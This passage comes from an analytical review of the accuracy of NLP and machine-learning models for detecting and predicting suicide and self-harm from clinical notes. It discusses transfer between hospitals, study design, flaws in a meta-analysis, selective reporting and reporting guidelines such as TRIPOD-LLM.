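**Hospital and year.** Rozova and colleagues provide the best estimate of how moving a system to another hospital affects its performance. They kept the model and threshold fixed, and annotators used the same definitions at both hospitals. AUC didn't change, but AUPRC fell by 0.06 and precision by 0.08. At the original hospital, sensitivity fell only from 0.79 to 0.76 over four further years. The overall figures for the regional hospital, however, don't show how widely performance varied over time. Precision dropped from early 2017 to early 2019 before recovering, and sensitivity declined from the second half of 2020.

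Rule-based systems may lose more accuracy when moved to a new institution. The review *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* lists results from a study of suicidality in patients with eating disorders, which used one method from South London and another from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The South London method has F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.68, and the New York method has scores of 0.87 and 0.72. If the higher score for each method comes from its home institution, F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.17 when the methods were moved.

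### Causes without a clean estimate

The AUC falls from about 0.99 for detection to between 0.82 and 0.88 for prediction. The veterans' AUCs are lower still, at 0.511 to 0.644, but the outcome there was death instead of self-harm, and the patients and models were also different, the controls were of equal risk, and there was a gap of several days before the event. Because all of these changed at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

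The choice of controls probably contributes most to the spread, since matching on the VA risk score removed all of that score's ability to rank patients. But this matching is bound to weaken the score more than it weakens the text models. The VA researchers could measure the effect on the text models by rerunning them with randomly chosen controls from the same facilities.

Other causes are in a similar position:

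- **Annotation rules.** Nobody has had two groups label the same notes under different definitions of suicidality and then scored one system against both sets.
- **Note type.** Mai and colleagues' comparison of note types in ScAN mixes how readable the notes are with how often they mention an attempt.
- **Death compared with self-harm as the outcome.** The studies that predict deaths from notes also tend to use different patients and controls.

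A small test, such as Carson and colleagues' with 15 patients, adds to the spread because it can push results either up or down, unlike the other causes. The high results are more likely to attract attention.

### What happens when the results are pooled

Spittal and colleagues pooled results from 53 machine learning studies of suicide and hospital-treated self-harm, most of which relied on structured data. Their results appear to provide an estimate of how much study design affects reported accuracy. For self-harm, the pooled AUC was 0.93 in case-control studies and 0.80 in cohort studies, which follow a defined group of patients. They argue that case-control studies overestimate accuracy because the design sets the prevalence. That explains inflated precision but not an inflated AUC, which depends on the kinds of people chosen as cases and controls.

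The 0.93 figure also combines different tasks. The meta-analysis is about prediction, but one of its 13 case-control estimates for self-harm comes from the South London attempt tool, which detects mentions of attempts that may be decades old. The meta-analysis lists it as a sample of 500 with a prevalence of 77.6%, as though the mentions were patients. Another estimate comes from the 600 emergency visits by children, in which reviewers looked for suicidality already present in the record. A third study compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy controls.

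Removing the two detection studies lowers the group's median sensitivity from 77.6% to 72.0%, still far above the 46% pooled from cohort studies, so mixing tasks explains only part of the difference. Thresholds may explain another part. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the top 5% of patients. For a rare outcome, this fixes specificity near 95% and leaves sensitivity low. The pooled likelihood ratios are almost identical in the two designs (9.2 and 9.4).

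A smaller problem is that the meta-analysis combines the South Carolina study's sensitivity and specificity from the prediction test with the sample size of the detection test set, 342. The prediction test apparently had 212 patients, so the study gets somewhat more weight than it should. Some of the pooled negative predictive values are also impossible. For self-harm, they are 90% and 96% at an assumed prevalence of 2.1%, but flagging nobody would give 97.9%.

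Spittal and colleagues report very little heterogeneity, with an adjusted I² of 1.6% to 11.4%. I² is meant to measure how much of the variation between studies is more than chance. The low values can't mean that the studies found similar accuracy, because sensitivity in the 13 case-control estimates ranges from 23% to 98%, and specificity from 30% to 99%.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and decided against pooling their results. They argue that meta-analysis is only suitable for summarising how specific models perform across several external validations. This seems right to me. If researchers test one unchanged system on the same task at ten hospitals, its average performance estimates what an eleventh hospital might expect, and the variation shows how far off that estimate could be. An average over different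 systems, targets and kinds of patients doesn't estimate anything a hospital could observe.

Chen and colleagues' triage system is one of the few for clinical notes that would qualify. Even so, its precision ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across three hospitals, so each hospital's figure would be more useful than an average.

Medians can mislead in the same way. In Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review, the median C index, which equals the AUC for a yes-or-no outcome, was 0.82 when researchers developed a model and 0.81 in external validation. This looks as though models lose almost nothing when they move. Broken down by outcome, the picture is different:

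| Outcome | Development | External validation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Non-fatal self-harm | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Either | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The combined outcome made up 13 of the 29 validations but only 40 of the 167 models, and its high scores obscure the losses for other outcomes. The rows also compare different sets of models, because researchers externally validated only 14 of the 167.

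Nobody appears to have published a meta-analysis limited to clinical notes, and the closest reviews only describe the studies. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* describes the methods used in 101 studies but does not pool their results or formally assess their risk of bias. Pigoni and colleagues found the 81 studies they reviewed too different to combine.

Arowosegbe and Oyelade reached the same decision, although their 20 studies also include text messages, recorded interviews and online counselling. They call the Vanderbilt search's precision consistently excellent, without mentioning that the figure applies to the 200 highest-ranked patients. They also cite a study by Zhong and colleagues in which NLP increased the number of pregnant women identified with suicidal behaviour 11-fold. In the Boston study described earlier, the estimated number only doubled,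 probably because the researchers searched the notes of less than 2% of the women without a code.

### Weak methods or different questions

The results may vary because many of the systems are old or poorly built, in which case the spread should shrink as better models replace them. If they vary instead because the studies address different questions about different people, most of the spread will remain even with better models.

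Three studies support the weak-methods explanation. In Paris, adding machine learning to a rule-based system raised precision from 0.51 to about 0.85. In Melbourne, learned models did far better than keyword searches. In the Oxford study, the language model's F1 score for self-harm more than 90 days old was 0.51, compared with 0.18 for the fine-tuned older model. The VA researchers used small encoders without fine-tuning, and nobody has published a test of a leading 2026 model on their patients. Such a model might find patterns in a long record that averaging over 200 notes obscures.

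But the pattern of results better fits the explanation that the studies addressed different questions. The lowest AUCs were reported six years after the highest, and more elaborate models show no general advantage in the wider prediction literature. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a median C index of 0.82 both for models with more candidate variables than recorded outcomes and for simpler models. Most of these models don't use clinical notes, so the comparison is only indirect evidence.

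Accuracy can also change while the software stays the same, as it did when the South Carolina researchers switched labels and when Mai and colleagues added easy hospital stays to the ScAN test. Better language models would not remove differences caused by the choice of labels or test cases.

Newer models handle timing better, but people find it hard too, partly because some notes don't record when something happened. This isn't limited to Oxford. Kormilitzin and colleagues cite a South London study of self-harm around pregnancy in which the kappa for timing was 0.62.

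I therefore expect the spread to narrow for detecting explicitly documented self-harm but persist for predicting suicide among patients of equal estimated risk. Detection is already close to the maximum AUC, and better models should bring the remaining weak systems up to it, especially in handling timing and unusual wording. The limit for prediction is unknown but probably well below 0.99, since many people who die by suicide don't tell a clinician beforehand. Running a current model on the VA's matched patients would be a good test. An AUC of 0.85 there, with no leakage from notes about the death, would be strong evidence for the weak-methods explanation.

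### Selective reporting and missing tests

Published figures are often the best of several results. The German result came from the best of 15 combinations of prompt and model, and the veterans' results in the earlier comparison came from the best of three encoders. Spittal and colleagues kept this selection in their meta-analysis by using each study's preferred model, and they still concluded that accuracy was too low for screening. They included 53 studies and excluded another 48 that didn't give enough information to reconstruct the true and false positives and negatives. It is unknown whether the excluded studies had worse results.

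Researchers also leave out unflattering measures. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that only 9% of models had been checked for calibration, which means testing whether, say, 5% of the patients given a 5% risk go on to have the outcome. Developers had corrected for rare outcomes by resampling or reweighting in 41 models, but recalibrated only one of them afterwards. A model can rank patients correctly by risk and still give badly wrong risk estimates, so its AUC doesn't reveal poor calibration.

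Only 8% of the 167 models had an external test, and only 17% were available in a form that would let outsiders run one. Note-based systems are even harder to test externally because the notes usually can't leave the hospital. In Melbourne, matching the original accuracy at the regional hospital took six years of local notes, and Rozova and colleagues estimate that labeling them would take 6,320 person-hours.

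Prospective tests, in which a system scores patients before anyone knows the outcome, are even rarer. Some published models couldn't be tested this way. Seyedsalehi and colleagues criticise studies that count back from the event for cases and from the last recorded visit for controls, because no clinician can know either date in advance. The Florida prediction test has the same design. The Melbourne test on four later years of notes comes closer, because the model was fixed on earlier records, but the researchers ran it on notes that had already been collected.

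### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD is a checklist for papers on models that diagnose a condition or predict an outcome. Spittal and colleagues considered 28 of its items relevant and found that studies met an average of 20. Only 11 of the 53 studies explained their sample size, 19 described how they handled missing data, and 11 explained how they divided patients into risk groups.

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update for machine learning, covers several causes of the spread. It asks researchers to define the outcome and its time horizon, explain how they assessed it, and give the number of participants with and without it. It also asks them to describe differences between the development and test data, explain any correction for rare outcomes and any later recalibration, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

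TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adds reporting items for language models. Researchers should name the exact model version, describe how they developed the prompts and on which data, and report how many annotators labelled the text, how much of it was labelled by more than one person, and how well the annotators agreed. Under these rules, the Dresden researchers would state whether they chose the prompt on the same 100 notes they used for the final score. Accuracy figures for a dataset like ScAN would appear alongside the fact that a second person reviewed only 2.6% of the notes.

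The most useful addition for comparing studies of clinical notes would be a few details about each paper's main test: the counts of true and false positives and negatives, whether those counts refer to mentions, notes, visits or patients, and the prevalence in the records from which the test sample came. Readers could then calculate every threshold-based measure in the first table above, and work out the precision to expect at their own hospital if sensitivity and specificity held there.
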